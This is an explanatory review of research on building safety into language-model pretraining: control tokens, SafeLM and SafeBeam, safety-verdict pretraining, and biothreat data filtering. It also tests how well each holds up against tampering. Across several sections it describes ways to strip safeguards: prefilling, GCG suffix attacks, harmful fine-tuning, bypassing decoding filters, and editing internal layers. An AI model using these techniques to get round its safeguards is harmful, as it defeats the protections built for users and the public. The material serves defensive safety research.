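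Korbak and colleagues report that the team behind Google's PaLM 2 got good results for toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. Maini and colleagues built on the idea by tagging harmful text with a warning.

Labels can also improve a model's general ability. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each web page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text and trained models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained on 160 billion tokens, matched one trained on 240 billion tokens without domain names. Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well, so the benefit seems to come from marking which pages share a source.

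A model trained only on labelled pages averaged 50.3 per cent on ten standard tests without labels, against 55.7 per cent for the ordinary model. Gao and colleagues therefore removed the labels for the last 10 per cent of training. This raised the average to 56.7 per cent, and the model still responded to labels afterwards. They ran each configuration once and did not study post-training.

Gao and colleagues' toxicity test helps with a weakness in the earlier work. Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify both to label the training text and to grade the models, and Prabhumoye and colleagues did the same with Perspective API. A model could do well by avoiding whatever the classifier flags, yet still produce offensive text that the classifier misses. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective API is biased against marginalised groups, which would affect both the labels and the grades.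 Gao and colleagues used labels that had nothing to do with toxicity. They reused Korbak and colleagues' test, graded by Detoxify, and put Wikipedia's domain name before the text to be generated. Toxicity was several times lower than for an ordinary model with no domain name. The domain name also helped the ordinary model, though less, so some of the effect comes from prompting.

### Who sets the label

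Everything so far assumes that the person running the model wants the good label. With open weights, users can leave it out or put the bad one in. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their toxic label would make a model generate toxic text. In their tests, plain-sentence labels reduced toxicity by 61 per cent, but 54 percentage points of that came from adding the non-toxic sentence to the prompt. Without it, the model was only a little less toxic than one with ordinary training.

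Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, object that control tokens still teach a model to produce the bad text and only suppress it later. They kept toxic words in the text the model reads but left its predictions of those words out of the training loss, so it learns from them only by predicting the harmless words that follow. In a second version, training also lowers the probability the model gives to the toxic words.

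To save compute, the experiment started from the second-to-last checkpoint of OLMo 1B and reran the final 4 billion tokens with the original settings, replacing about 5 per cent of the text with Reddit posts that OLMo's toxicity filter had rejected. Each method had three runs. Models trained with either method generated much less toxic text than a model trained on the same posts in the ordinary way, and a simple classifier reading their internal states was better at spotting toxic comments. Neither method uses a label that a user could change. The models saw toxic posts only at the very end of training, so the experiment is closer to late fine-tuning than to a full pretraining run.

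Castillo and colleagues made the labels more powerful. Their 3-billion-parameter model, MANCELLE-3B, has 844 labels instead of two, each for a group of related features of the text. Software finds these features in each training segment by examining the internal activity of another model, Google's Gemma 3. A separate part of the network processes the labels, and the part that generates text can use its output but can't change it. Because the labels are no longer in the same stream as the prompt, they should be harder for a prompt to override.

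Researchers steered MANCELLE-3B towards one of 50 concepts and had an automated attacker add text to the prompt to remove the concept from the reply. The model kept 92 per cent of its score for expressing the concept. Qwen2.5-3B, a stronger open-weight model steered by written instructions, kept 26 per cent. A smaller Pythia model fine-tuned on examples of such instructions kept 85 per cent, so MANCELLE's advantage depends a good deal on which model it is compared with. A 400-million-parameter version of MANCELLE also beat a matched model without the separate channel. The concepts were general topics and styles, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about harmful content.

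Castillo and colleagues also estimate that labelling enough fresh text for one pass would take about half as much computing as the pretraining itself. Korbak and colleagues expected scoring to take little computing next to training, because a small classifier can do it. To reduce the labelling, Castillo and colleagues trained on 54 billion tokens nearly ten times over, and they blame this repetition for slightly lower scores than Pythia's on knowledge and coding tests.

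In most of Castillo and colleagues' tests, attackers could change only the model's input. When an attack could write directly into the network's layers, it removed most of the steering. Anyone who downloads the weights can do the same, or set the labels to whatever they like.

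## Can a model learn to refuse harmful requests during pretraining?

Control tokens keep a model away from bad text only while the person running it uses the good label. Maini and colleagues wanted a base model that would respond safely to harmful requests by default. Their method, Safety Pretraining, uses other language models to rewrite the harmful part of the pretraining text as explanations, refusals and moral lessons. They trained SafeLM, a family of 1.7-billion-parameter models, on the resulting data. They intervene during pretraining because they doubt that post-training can remove harmful behaviour the model has already learned.

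### Scoring the web pages

The pipeline begins with a written scale from 0 to 5. A page gets the highest score that any part of it deserves:

- 0: nothing unsuitable, even for children
- 1: mild swearing, or passing mentions of alcohol
- 2: minor insults, or casual financial, legal or medical advice
- 3: stereotypes about social groups, sexual content that isn't graphic, moderate violence
- 4: slurs, extremist beliefs, conspiracy theories, detailed references to crime
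- 5: hate speech, threats, instructions for illegal acts, or someone's private details

Much of the scale concerns what is fit for a young audience, so a page can lose its 0 for a single "damn".

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, applied the scale to a sample of FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. For the full corpus, Maini and colleagues used two classifiers. One was Qwen 2.5-7B, an open-weight language model that received the same written instructions. The other was a much smaller embedding model (software that turns a text into a list of numbers), which they fine-tuned on scored examples. The final score of a document $d$ is the higher of the two:

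$$s(d) = \max\bigl(s_{\text{Qwen}}(d),\ s_{\text{embedding}}(d)\bigr)$$

A page therefore counts as fully safe only if both classifiers give it a 0. This rule misses fewer unsafe pages but flags more harmless ones. Small language models tend to overrate danger. Llama 3.1-8B, which the researchers also tried as a scorer, gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. Such mistakes matter less here than in a filter that only removes pages, because most flagged pages return to the training data in another form.

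### Rewriting, refusing and explaining

Llama 3.1-8B rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3 for pupils of about twelve. Templates chosen at random set the format, such as a podcast script, a textbook chapter, or a conversation between parent and child. The model was instructed to keep the ideas, explain why the sensitive ones are sensitive, and make every sentence harmless even out of context. Earlier versions of the instructions had produced bland summaries that left out important details. The resulting dataset, SafeWeb, contains over 100 billion tokens.

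One published example turns a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains lynching and racism. The child describes people hanging from trees, although the original page mentions no trees. The rewriting model can evidently add details that are not in the source, and at 100 billion tokens nobody can check every addition.

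Pages that scored 4 or 5 became refusal dialogues in a dataset called RefuseWeb. In each dialogue, the assistant declines politely, explains the problem and, where possible, suggests an alternative. The training software replaced "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations so that the model would not associate refusal with one chat format. Llama 3.1-8B then turned the dialogues into short articles that teach the same lesson in the style of an educational website. Maini and colleagues call these articles the moral-education data.

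They also insert a warning token, which they call a harmfulness tag, at random positions in harmful passages only. The number of tags is 5 per cent of each passage's length.

Here is how the pipeline would treat an invented forum post that tells readers how to ring pensioners, pose as their bank and empty their accounts:

| Step | Result for this post |
|---|---|
| Scoring | Qwen gives it a 5 for instructions to commit fraud and the embedding classifier gives it a 3, so its score is 5 |
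| Rewriting | None, because the score is above 3 |
| Refusal dialogue | A student asks a teacher for a script for such a call. The teacher declines, explains that people lose their savings this way, and offers to help with a warning leaflet |
| Moral lesson | A short article explains how these calls exploit trust and why that is wrong |
| Tagging | The original post carries the warning token at about one position in twenty |

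### SafeBeam

The tag matters when the model generates text. During training the model has to predict the tag along with everything else, and the tag turns up at about one position in twenty in harmful text and nowhere else. If the model learns this pattern well, the probability it gives to the tag $\tau$ after some text $y$ should be roughly

$$f(\tau \mid y) \approx 0.05 \times P(\text{harmful} \mid y)$$

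so the tag works as a built-in harm detector. SafeBeam, the decoding method that Maini and colleagues designed around it, is a version of beam search, which keeps several unfinished texts at once and extends them in parallel. At each step, SafeBeam does the following:

1. Extend each of the $k$ unfinished texts with its $N$ most probable next tokens.
2. For each extended text, look up the probability that the tag would come next.
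3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability.
4. Keep the $k$ most probable of the remaining candidates.

With 4 texts and 10 possible tokens for each, SafeBeam would compare 40 candidates, drop 20 and keep 4 of the rest. It always drops half, however harmful the candidates are, so if all 40 continue a harmful answer, the output stays harmful. The method therefore needs at least a few harmless continuations among the probable ones, which the refusal dialogues probably help supply.

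### What the SafeLM tests found

Maini and colleagues trained their models with SmolLM2's published settings. They then gave every model the same kind of post-training, on ordinary chats plus a standard set of safety examples, so the comparison model also had normal safety training. Models with the tag also saw some tagged examples at this stage. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a benign dataset of school maths problems.

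They measured the attack success rate at each of these points. For the base models, they turned harmful requests into unfinished texts for the model to complete. Maini and colleagues reported these rates, in per cent, in the first version of the paper:

| Model | Base model | After post-training | After maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1 | 1.6 | 38.8 |
| Safety Pretraining | 28.8 | 0.7 | 23.0 |
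| Safety Pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6 | 0.0 | 8.3 |

After post-training, all three models look safe. The maths problems then undo most of the ordinary model's safety training and leave its rate close to its base model's.

The headline result in the NeurIPS 2025 version is the fall from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent, which corresponds to the last column. Maini and colleagues present it as the effect of safety-pretrained models, but nearly half of it comes from SafeBeam. Without SafeBeam, the rate fell by 15.8 points, to 23.0 per cent. They also describe the safety-pretrained models as highly robust to benign fine-tuning, but this fits only the SafeBeam row, since without SafeBeam the rate rose from 0.7 to 23.0 per cent.

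### What each ingredient added

The team also added the ingredients one at a time, without SafeBeam. The table shows the attack success rate after maths fine-tuning and the average score on nine standard tests of general ability, both in per cent.

| Training text | Attack success rate | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| All raw web text | 38.8 | 42.8 |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
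| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6 | 43.5 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 | not reported separately |
| Plus moral education | 23.0 | 42.9 |

Removing every flagged page made the model slightly worse at refusing. Maini and colleagues' explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe text has no chance to learn how to respond to it.

In their own figures, the largest gain came from the rewritten pages, not from moral education as they claim. The rewritten pages lowered the rate by 10.2 points from the score-0 model, and the refusal dialogues lowered it by another 8.5. Moral education lowered it by 2.1 points according to the chart, or 5.1 according to the text of the paper, which gives the final rate as 20.0 per cent. Moral education might have done more if it had come first, because it was added last, when there was less left to gain, and it retells the same lessons as the refusal dialogues.

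Differences of two to five points, including the rise from score-0 filtering and the moral-education result, could also be noise, because the chart shows no spread across repeated runs. The card for the released base model, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B*, published by the Carnegie Mellon group behind the work, lists one random seed and a run of 600 billion tokens. The 15.8-point drop from the whole package is much harder to explain as noise.

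Maini and colleagues also compared tagging during pretraining with tagging only during fine-tuning. After the maths problems, the attack success rate was about 8 per cent for the model with tags in pretraining and about 30 per cent for an ordinary model that met the tag only in fine-tuning. They conclude that the tag has to come early. But the full recipe also scored 8 per cent, so the first model probably had the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons too, in which case the models differed in much more than the timing of the tag. The best time to start safety interventions also seems to depend on decoding, since Sam and colleagues found that it changes with whether the tests use SafeBeam.

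### General ability and refusing too much

The average ability score barely changed, which suggests that Safety Pretraining did no broad damage. This is weak evidence because small models do badly on several of these tests anyway. All the models scored between 27 and 29 per cent on MMLU, a four-option test on which guessing gives 25 per cent, and around 20 per cent on a five-option test of common sense, so neither test could show much loss of ability. From raw text to the full mixture, scores fell from 7.0 to 4.7 per cent on the maths test and from 35.2 to 33.3 per cent on trivia questions.

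A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the attack tests, so the researchers also gave the models 300 harmless requests that sound dangerous. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into helpful, unhelpful, partly refused and fully refused. Safety Pretraining produced somewhat more helpful answers than ordinary pretraining in this test. This does not match the paper's introduction, which mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal.

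### Safety checks inside the text

In June 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues at Tsinghua University proposed teaching a model to check its own output, a method they call Safety Reflection Pretraining (*Beyond Safe Data*, 2026). They split each pretraining document into segments of whole sentences, up to about 100 words long. A small classifier, Qwen3Guard, judged each segment, and they inserted its label right after the segment, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the type of harm. After an "Unsafe" label they also inserted the end-of-document token, so the model would learn to stop there.

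They treated the post-training examples the same way, but added a verdict on the user's request before the reply. An assistant trained this way judges the request, writes a few sentences, judges those, and continues or stops. The verdicts always follow the text they describe and work with ordinary decoding, whereas SafeLM's tag can appear anywhere in a harmful passage, even before the harmful part, and the model needs SafeBeam to use it well.

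Li, Tang and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They compared three models: one with the verdicts, one without, and the released SafeLM. All three refused nearly every direct request, so the team tried stronger attacks:

- Prefilling: the attacker writes the first 20 characters of a harmful reply, and the model has to continue from there.
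- GCG: a program searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when the attacker adds it to a request.
- Fine-tuning: the attacker trains the model further, either on school maths or on harmful requests with harmful answers.

The model with the verdicts had the lowest attack success rate every time. After harmful fine-tuning, its rate was 7 per cent, compared with more than 75 per cent for the other two models. SafeLM's rate was still above 60 per cent with SafeBeam switched on.

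SafeLM is not a matched comparison, since it trained on six times as many tokens, from a different mixture and with different post-training. A better comparison is a model trained on the verdicts only in post-training, which differs from the model given verdicts from the start only in its pretraining. It recognised 80.4 per cent of unsafe replies, against 91.2 per cent for the model with early verdicts, though its unsafe verdicts were correct slightly more often (97.8 per cent against 94.9). Both models kept the habit of checking after fine-tuning on maths problems, but harmful fine-tuning quickly erased it in the model that had learned it late. Early verdicts had the same advantage in models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, though the gap in recognising unsafe text narrowed somewhat as the models grew.

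### Harmful answers from safe text

Li, Tang and colleagues designed the verdicts because they suspect that a model trained only on safe data could still combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. Real corpora are too messy to test this, so they built an artificial one, MedSafetyWorld, about invented drugs and their effects.

It contains forward statements, which go from drug to effect ("drug B leads to heart failure"), and reverse statements, which go from effect to drug ("heart failure can be caused by drug B"). Only reverse statements about dangerous effects count as harmful, because they would help someone who wants to hurt another person. A forward statement about a dangerous effect is an ordinary warning about side effects.

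The team pretrained models of 135 million parameters on versions of this corpus and taught them all to refuse harmful questions. When they removed only the harmful statements, prefilling still drew out harmful answers 30.6 per cent of the time, and the rate after benign fine-tuning was 43.2 per cent. The model had learned from the warnings which drugs are dangerous, and from the safe reverse statements how to go from an effect to a drug, so it could work out the missing answers. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings led to higher rates, at 43.0 and 62.0 per cent respectively.

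Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero but reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent. Removing the harmful statements and adding the verdicts gave rates of 7.6 and 2.2 per cent, with accuracy at 75.0 per cent.

This is good evidence that a model can learn harmful answers from safe text, but it can't show how often that happens with real text. The researchers built the corpus so that each harmful answer is the reverse of a harmless fact. Instructions for a real weapon may involve many steps that no collection of harmless pages contains, in which case removing those instructions could work much better. The rewriting in MedSafetyWorld also used a fixed template and was much cruder than the conversations and lessons in SafeWeb.

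### How safe is a natively safe model?

Maini and colleagues describe SafeLM as "natively safe", meaning safe before any safety training. Without SafeBeam, however, the base model complied with 28.8 per cent of the harmful prompts. That rate is about a third lower than an ordinary base model's, but still far from safe.

The grading may also make small models look safer than they are. For the attack tests, Maini and colleagues used a classifier from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. The classifier is a language model that judges whether a reply is an instance of the harmful behaviour, and it is told not to count vague or very short replies. A 1.7-billion-parameter model often rambles, so some of its "safe" replies may be failed attempts to help. Li, Tang and colleagues noticed the same problem and reported two measures for prefilling and GCG. One counted replies that contained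 no standard refusal phrase, and the other used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether the reply went along with the request. Unlike Korbak and colleagues, both teams at least used a different model for grading than for labelling the training text.

The first SafeLM paper also used mild tests, consisting of direct requests, unfinished sentences and a round of maths training. A model would meet all of these in ordinary use, and none involves an opponent who adapts. Li, Tang and colleagues found that prefilling and GCG both easily got past SafeLM's safeguards.

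Anyone who downloads the weights can also avoid SafeBeam, because it is part of the software that chooses the next token and the weights work just as well with ordinary decoding. A company that runs SafeLM for its customers can keep SafeBeam on and expect roughly the 8.4 per cent. Someone who runs the model at home and wants harmful answers would leave it off, so their starting figure after maths fine-tuning is 23.0 per cent, before any deliberate attack.

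Safety Reflection Pretraining has a similar weakness, as its developers acknowledge. They assumed that the company providing the model keeps the weights private and sells fine-tuning as a service. It can then add about 30 of its own safety examples to each customer's training data and start every reply with the marker that opens a verdict, which prompts the model to check itself. Removing both measures raised the attack success rate from 0 to 20.75 per cent after maths fine-tuning and from 7 to 79.5 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. Adding a short line of reasoning to each verdict made prefilling and GCG less effective, but harmful fine-tuning still broke the safeguard.

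## What does a model lack when hazardous biology text is left out?

Refusals and safety checks protect a model only while it keeps using them, and Li, Tang and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning can make it stop. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted a model that would have little hazardous knowledge to reveal even after such fine-tuning. They removed text related to biological weapons from a large public corpus, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest, and tested the models' knowledge. On the harder of two tests, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. Filtering hardly changed their general ability. It is less clear how much ordinary medical knowledge they lost, or whether the method would work as well on knowledge that is truly dangerous.

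The experiment dealt only with biothreat proxy knowledge, which is harmless biology closely related to the dangerous kind, so O'Brien and colleagues could be fairly open about their data and results.

### Three documents in the filter

The filter has two stages, a keyword blocklist and a classifier. To build the blocklist, the team started with 15,231 scientific papers that experts had labelled as containing proxy knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B picked out the technical terms in each paper and checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk. The team kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of its appearances were in proxy papers rather than general biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms.

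A training document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus. Any other document goes to the second stage, which the researchers call escalation. ModernBERT-Large, a small model they fine-tuned as a classifier, then estimates the probability that the document contains proxy knowledge. The software removes the document if the estimate is above a threshold.

The classifier's training examples were mostly scientific papers, but most of the corpus is web pages. So the team had a language model rewrite the papers as lectures, articles and exams, and added about 75,000 real web pages that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled.

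O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the process with three short texts:

| Text | Blocklist | Classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Albert Camus was a French-Algerian philosopher." | Finds no blocked term | Does not run | Keep |
| "Cover your cough to prevent spreading pathogens." | Finds "pathogens" and escalates | Gives a probability below the threshold | Keep |
| A text that begins to list the steps for creating a pathogen | Finds "pathogen" and escalates | Gives a probability above the threshold | Remove |

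The examples are simplified, because in the real filter one blocked term is not enough to escalate a document. In the pretraining data, 91.58 per cent of documents passed the blocklist, and the other 8.42 per cent, about 34.5 million, would go to the classifier.

The filter needs little computing compared with training. One full training run took about $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. Building the two-stage filter and running it on both the pretraining and midtraining data took about $2.62 \times 10^{20}$, so the extra cost was

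$$\frac{2.62 \times 10^{20}}{3.14 \times 10^{22}} \approx 0.83\%$$

About half of this went to generating examples to train the classifier, which a developer would need to do only once. Training the models cost more. A $476,000 computing contract covered the pretraining runs for the whole project.

### The strong and weak filters

The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document that the blocklist flags. It would remove the advice about coughing if that text contained a second blocked term. The weak filter also removes every flagged document from the pretraining data, but it uses the classifier on the midtraining data. The team also trained a model with an "extra weak" filter, which uses the classifier in both stages and has a much higher threshold.

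| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Midtraining documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8.42 per cent | 9.36 per cent |
| Weak | 8.42 per cent | 4.96 per cent |
| Extra weak | 0.94 per cent | 2.02 per cent |

The weak filter removed a document if the classifier's estimated probability that it contained proxy knowledge exceeded 0.0105. The extra weak filter used a threshold of 0.5. The researchers chose to remove too much because they wanted to miss as little as possible.

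In a test on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98 per cent of those with proxy knowledge, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged contained any. The 44 per cent figure would probably be lower in the real corpus, because proxy documents made up more than a third of the test set and are surely much rarer on the web.

A sample of the midtraining documents that the weak filter removed includes a paper on infections and Crohn's disease, but also a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. They did not measure the filters' accuracy on the real training data because that would have meant labelling a great many documents.

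### Training the models

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Half of the midtraining data was web pages the model had not seen before. The rest was mainly scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and instruction-following examples.

A filter can only remove knowledge that the model would otherwise have, so the team needed an unfiltered model that knew a fair amount of proxy biology. They included more science than usual in its training data and trained it until it could answer about half the questions on the full biology test.

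According to the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, all the models had the same training except for the filtering and the repeated or replacement text that kept the token counts equal. None of them had any post-training, so the scores are for base models.

### A test that rewards guessing

The team measured proxy knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP test that Anthropic's researchers also used. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced the test. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions written by subject experts on topics such as virology, the history of biological weapons, and viruses that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

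A model can score well above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test, without knowing any biology. Test writers often put more detail into the correct answer, which tends to make it the longest. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent.

Three larger language models were then given the answer options without the questions, and scored 54.7, 51.4 and 50.1 per cent. All three chose the correct answer for 405 of the questions, whereas three independent random guessers would all be right on only about 20. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, probably had not memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before the test's release.

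The researchers made two stricter versions of the test. The robust multiple-choice version leaves out those 405 questions and keeps the other 868.

The cloze version hides the options from the model. The software gives the model the question and calculates how probable each possible answer would be as the next piece of text. For an answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ after a question $q$, the score is

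$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \pi(a_j \mid q, a_{<j})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives each token. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by $n$ matters because each extra token lowers the total probability, which would put long answers at a disadvantage. The model never sees the options side by side, so it can't compare them. The team left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those where one option is "both A and C". That left 1,076.

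The robust version still contains some questions whose answers a model could guess, because the researchers dropped a question only if all three models got it right. The published percentages imply that the three models would get between 27 and 34 per cent of the remaining 868 right without reading the questions. A realistic baseline for a model that is good at guessing is therefore probably above 25 per cent. The cloze version should be a better measure of a model's knowledge.

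### What the filtered models knew

The table shows the main results in per cent. The last column is the average score on LAMBADA, MMLU (57 academic subjects), and two tests of common sense, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation).

| Model | WMDP-Bio, robust | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
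| Extra weak filter | 38.0 | 29.4 | 44.1 | 55.8 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 | – |

On the cloze version, the unfiltered model scored 11 points above chance. The strong filter reduced the score to chance. The weak filter left it 1.8 points above chance, which could be luck, since the standard error for random guessing on 1,076 questions is about 1.3 points.

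On the robust version, the filtered models' lead over chance was half the unfiltered model's or slightly more. Some of that lead may reflect real knowledge, but their scores of 34 or 35 per cent are also close to what the larger models scored without being shown the questions.

EleutherAI's published scores also suggest that multiple-choice results depend partly on test-taking skill. Midtraining, which includes many exam-style examples, raised the unfiltered model's score on the robust version by 4.7 points but its cloze score by only 0.3.

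O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach a filtered model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the proxy papers with incorrect facts and added the rewritten papers late in training. They expected the model's test scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. False facts should not help a model answer correctly, so the team suspects that the text made the model more familiar with biological language and therefore better at picking up cues in the test.

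The filtered models may have done worse simply because the filter had removed examples of multiple-choice questions, leaving them with less practice. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples, after running the blocklist on them. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust version, and the gap between them stayed just under 10 points, so lack of practice does not explain the difference.

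The result also seems to hold across training runs. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with all four combinations of the one-stage and two-stage filters in pretraining and midtraining. The models scored 34 to 37 per cent on the robust version and 24 to 27 per cent on the cloze version. Small differences between the filters mean little, because the paper's tables give scores for the same model that differ by up to 0.7 points.

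The extra weak filter removed less than 1 per cent of the pretraining documents, a ninth as many as the strong filter, yet it produced about 60 per cent of the strong filter's effect on both versions of the test. Much of the proxy knowledge therefore seems to come from a small part of the corpus that a classifier can find.

At this point, filtering had no clear advantage over circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a topic. Circuit breaking did better on the robust version and about as well on the cloze version. The case for filtering depends more on how well the models resist tampering.

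### General ability and ordinary biology

Nearly all of the weak filter's apparent gain in general ability comes from LAMBADA, where the score rose from 47.1 to 54.1 per cent. LAMBADA scores were unstable throughout the project, and the unfiltered model's score had dropped by 16 points during midtraining. The safest reading is that the weak filter did no measurable harm to general ability, and that the strong filter may have lowered the MMLU score by a point or two.

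To check ordinary biology, the team separated MMLU's high-school and college biology subjects from 53 subjects outside biology. They show the biology scores only as bars in a chart, without figures. They describe the effects on the general tests as a whole as minor, but explicitly claim no net loss only for abilities outside biology.

School biology is less at risk than medical research. A page on photosynthesis or inheritance is unlikely to contain two terms from a blocklist of specialised virology, but the list also includes "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine", which are common in medical research. A model trained without such documents could be less useful to a doctor or a vaccine researcher. The separate biology test would probably miss this, because O'Brien and colleagues excluded virology and medical genetics from both parts of MMLU on the grounds that these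 subjects overlap too much with WMDP-Bio.

### From proxy knowledge to real danger

A low score on WMDP-Bio means that a model can't recall certain facts. Causing harm would take much more than facts, including practical laboratory skills and the ability to plan and fix problems along the way. O'Brien and colleagues note that the test does not measure these abilities directly, so the score alone can't prove that a model is dangerous or safe. A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in its prompt.

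The unfiltered model was also fairly weak, scoring 43 per cent on the robust version against 64.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size. The experiment therefore removed less knowledge than a filter would have to remove from a stronger model. The result partly addresses the concern in MedSafetyWorld that a model might reconstruct missing facts from harmless text, because the strong-filter model showed no sign of doing so on the cloze version. A larger model that is better at reasoning might still do so.

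The test probably overstates how well the filter works, because the papers that the team used to build the blocklist and train the classifier include the ones that the benchmark's developers used to write the questions. The filter was therefore aimed precisely at the topics on the test. A dangerous topic that those papers don't cover could pass through the filter, and the test would not detect it. This is a reason to treat the scores as close to the best case, though they do show that a filter with a well-defined target can remove a body of specialised knowledge from a corpus of 410 million documents.

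To do the same for truly dangerous knowledge, a developer would need a similar collection of labelled examples, compiled by people allowed to handle the material. O'Brien and colleagues published their unfiltered training data, models and both versions of the test, and held back only the documents they had filtered out. A developer working with dangerous material would also have to keep the labelled examples and test questions secret, so the result would be much harder for outsiders to check.

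## How much tampering did the biology-filtered models withstand?

A filtered model that fails a biology test may still learn the missing facts quickly if someone trains it on them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related papers and retested them. The models learned some of the material but stayed behind the unfiltered model throughout, and they resisted the training far better than models with the best post-training safeguards the team could find. Later tests by other groups suggest that the protection is weaker than this result implies.

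### Why tampering matters for open weights

Once a company releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor what users ask, block some answers or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* points out that nobody can recall a model after its release, and that anyone can alter it and share the altered copy. Modified text models without safeguards are already widespread.

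A safeguard in an open-weight model has to survive further training by people who want to remove it. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards consistently failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update to the model's weights.

In their summary, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish tamper resistance from tamper robustness. They hope filtering will be enough against people who have little data, but don't expect it to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data. They count filtering as tamper-resistant if the model's WMDP-Bio score is still below the unfiltered model's after tampering. This is a fairly low bar, because even a slightly lower score would pass.

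### Circuit breaking

The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which changes how a finished model processes a chosen topic. Suppose $h_0(x)$ is the list of numbers that the original model computes at some layer when it reads text $x$, and $h(x)$ is the same list after the treatment. Circuit breaking trains the model towards two goals:

$$h(x) \approx h_0(x) \ \text{for harmless text}, \qquad h(x) \cdot h_0(x) \approx 0 \ \text{for text on the unwanted topic}$$

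A dot product of zero means the new numbers point in an unrelated direction, so the later layers can't use them. The model should work as before on harmless text. The team applied this method to the unfiltered model at six of its 32 layers.

The researchers also tried a version with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations during training to bring out unwanted answers and teaches the model to withhold them anyway. They chose this method and circuit breaking because earlier comparisons had found circuit breaking the most tamper-resistant and latent adversarial training a modest improvement. They left out a third method, designed specifically for tamper resistance, because it takes a lot of computing and earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

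### Fine-tuning on the biothreat papers

For the main test, the team trained models on the 24,453 scientific papers that WMDP's developers had labelled as containing biothreat proxy knowledge. Each run went through the papers twice, for about 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps. Some runs adjusted all the weights, while others adjusted only a small set of added weights.

The circuit-broken models returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of fine-tuning, with or without the adversarial training. The filtered models' scores also rose, but were still noticeably lower than the unfiltered model's when fine-tuning ended. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as an improvement of more than an order of magnitude over the post-training safeguards. They don't know how much more fine-tuning it would take to undo the filter completely.

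Stephen Casper, one of the study's two lead authors, told the University of Oxford that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". His claim is too strong, because the filtered models did gain proxy knowledge during the attack.

The 10,000-step test was long by the standards of the field. The team listed ten earlier studies of this kind, whose longest runs ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps. But steps differ in size. One of those studies used up to 128 examples per step, compared with 16 here, so this test had 20 times as many steps as that study's longest run but only about 2.5 times as many examples. The test's 305 million tokens were also only about 0.055 per cent of the 550 billion that each model originally trained on.

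Fine-tuning on these papers was an especially hard attack for the filter to withstand because WMDP's questions came from them. To see whether other text would work better, the team also fine-tuned on 80,000 of the midtraining documents that their classifier had rated most likely to contain proxy knowledge. With the same number of tokens, these documents raised scores less than the papers did, especially on the cloze version of WMDP. The researchers expect the difference to shrink if an attacker had everything the filter removed.

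### Fine-tuning with no harmful aim

The team also fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to see what happens when someone adapts a model for an ordinary purpose. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their biothreat proxy knowledge, although the new text wasn't about biothreats. The filtered models' scores did not change.

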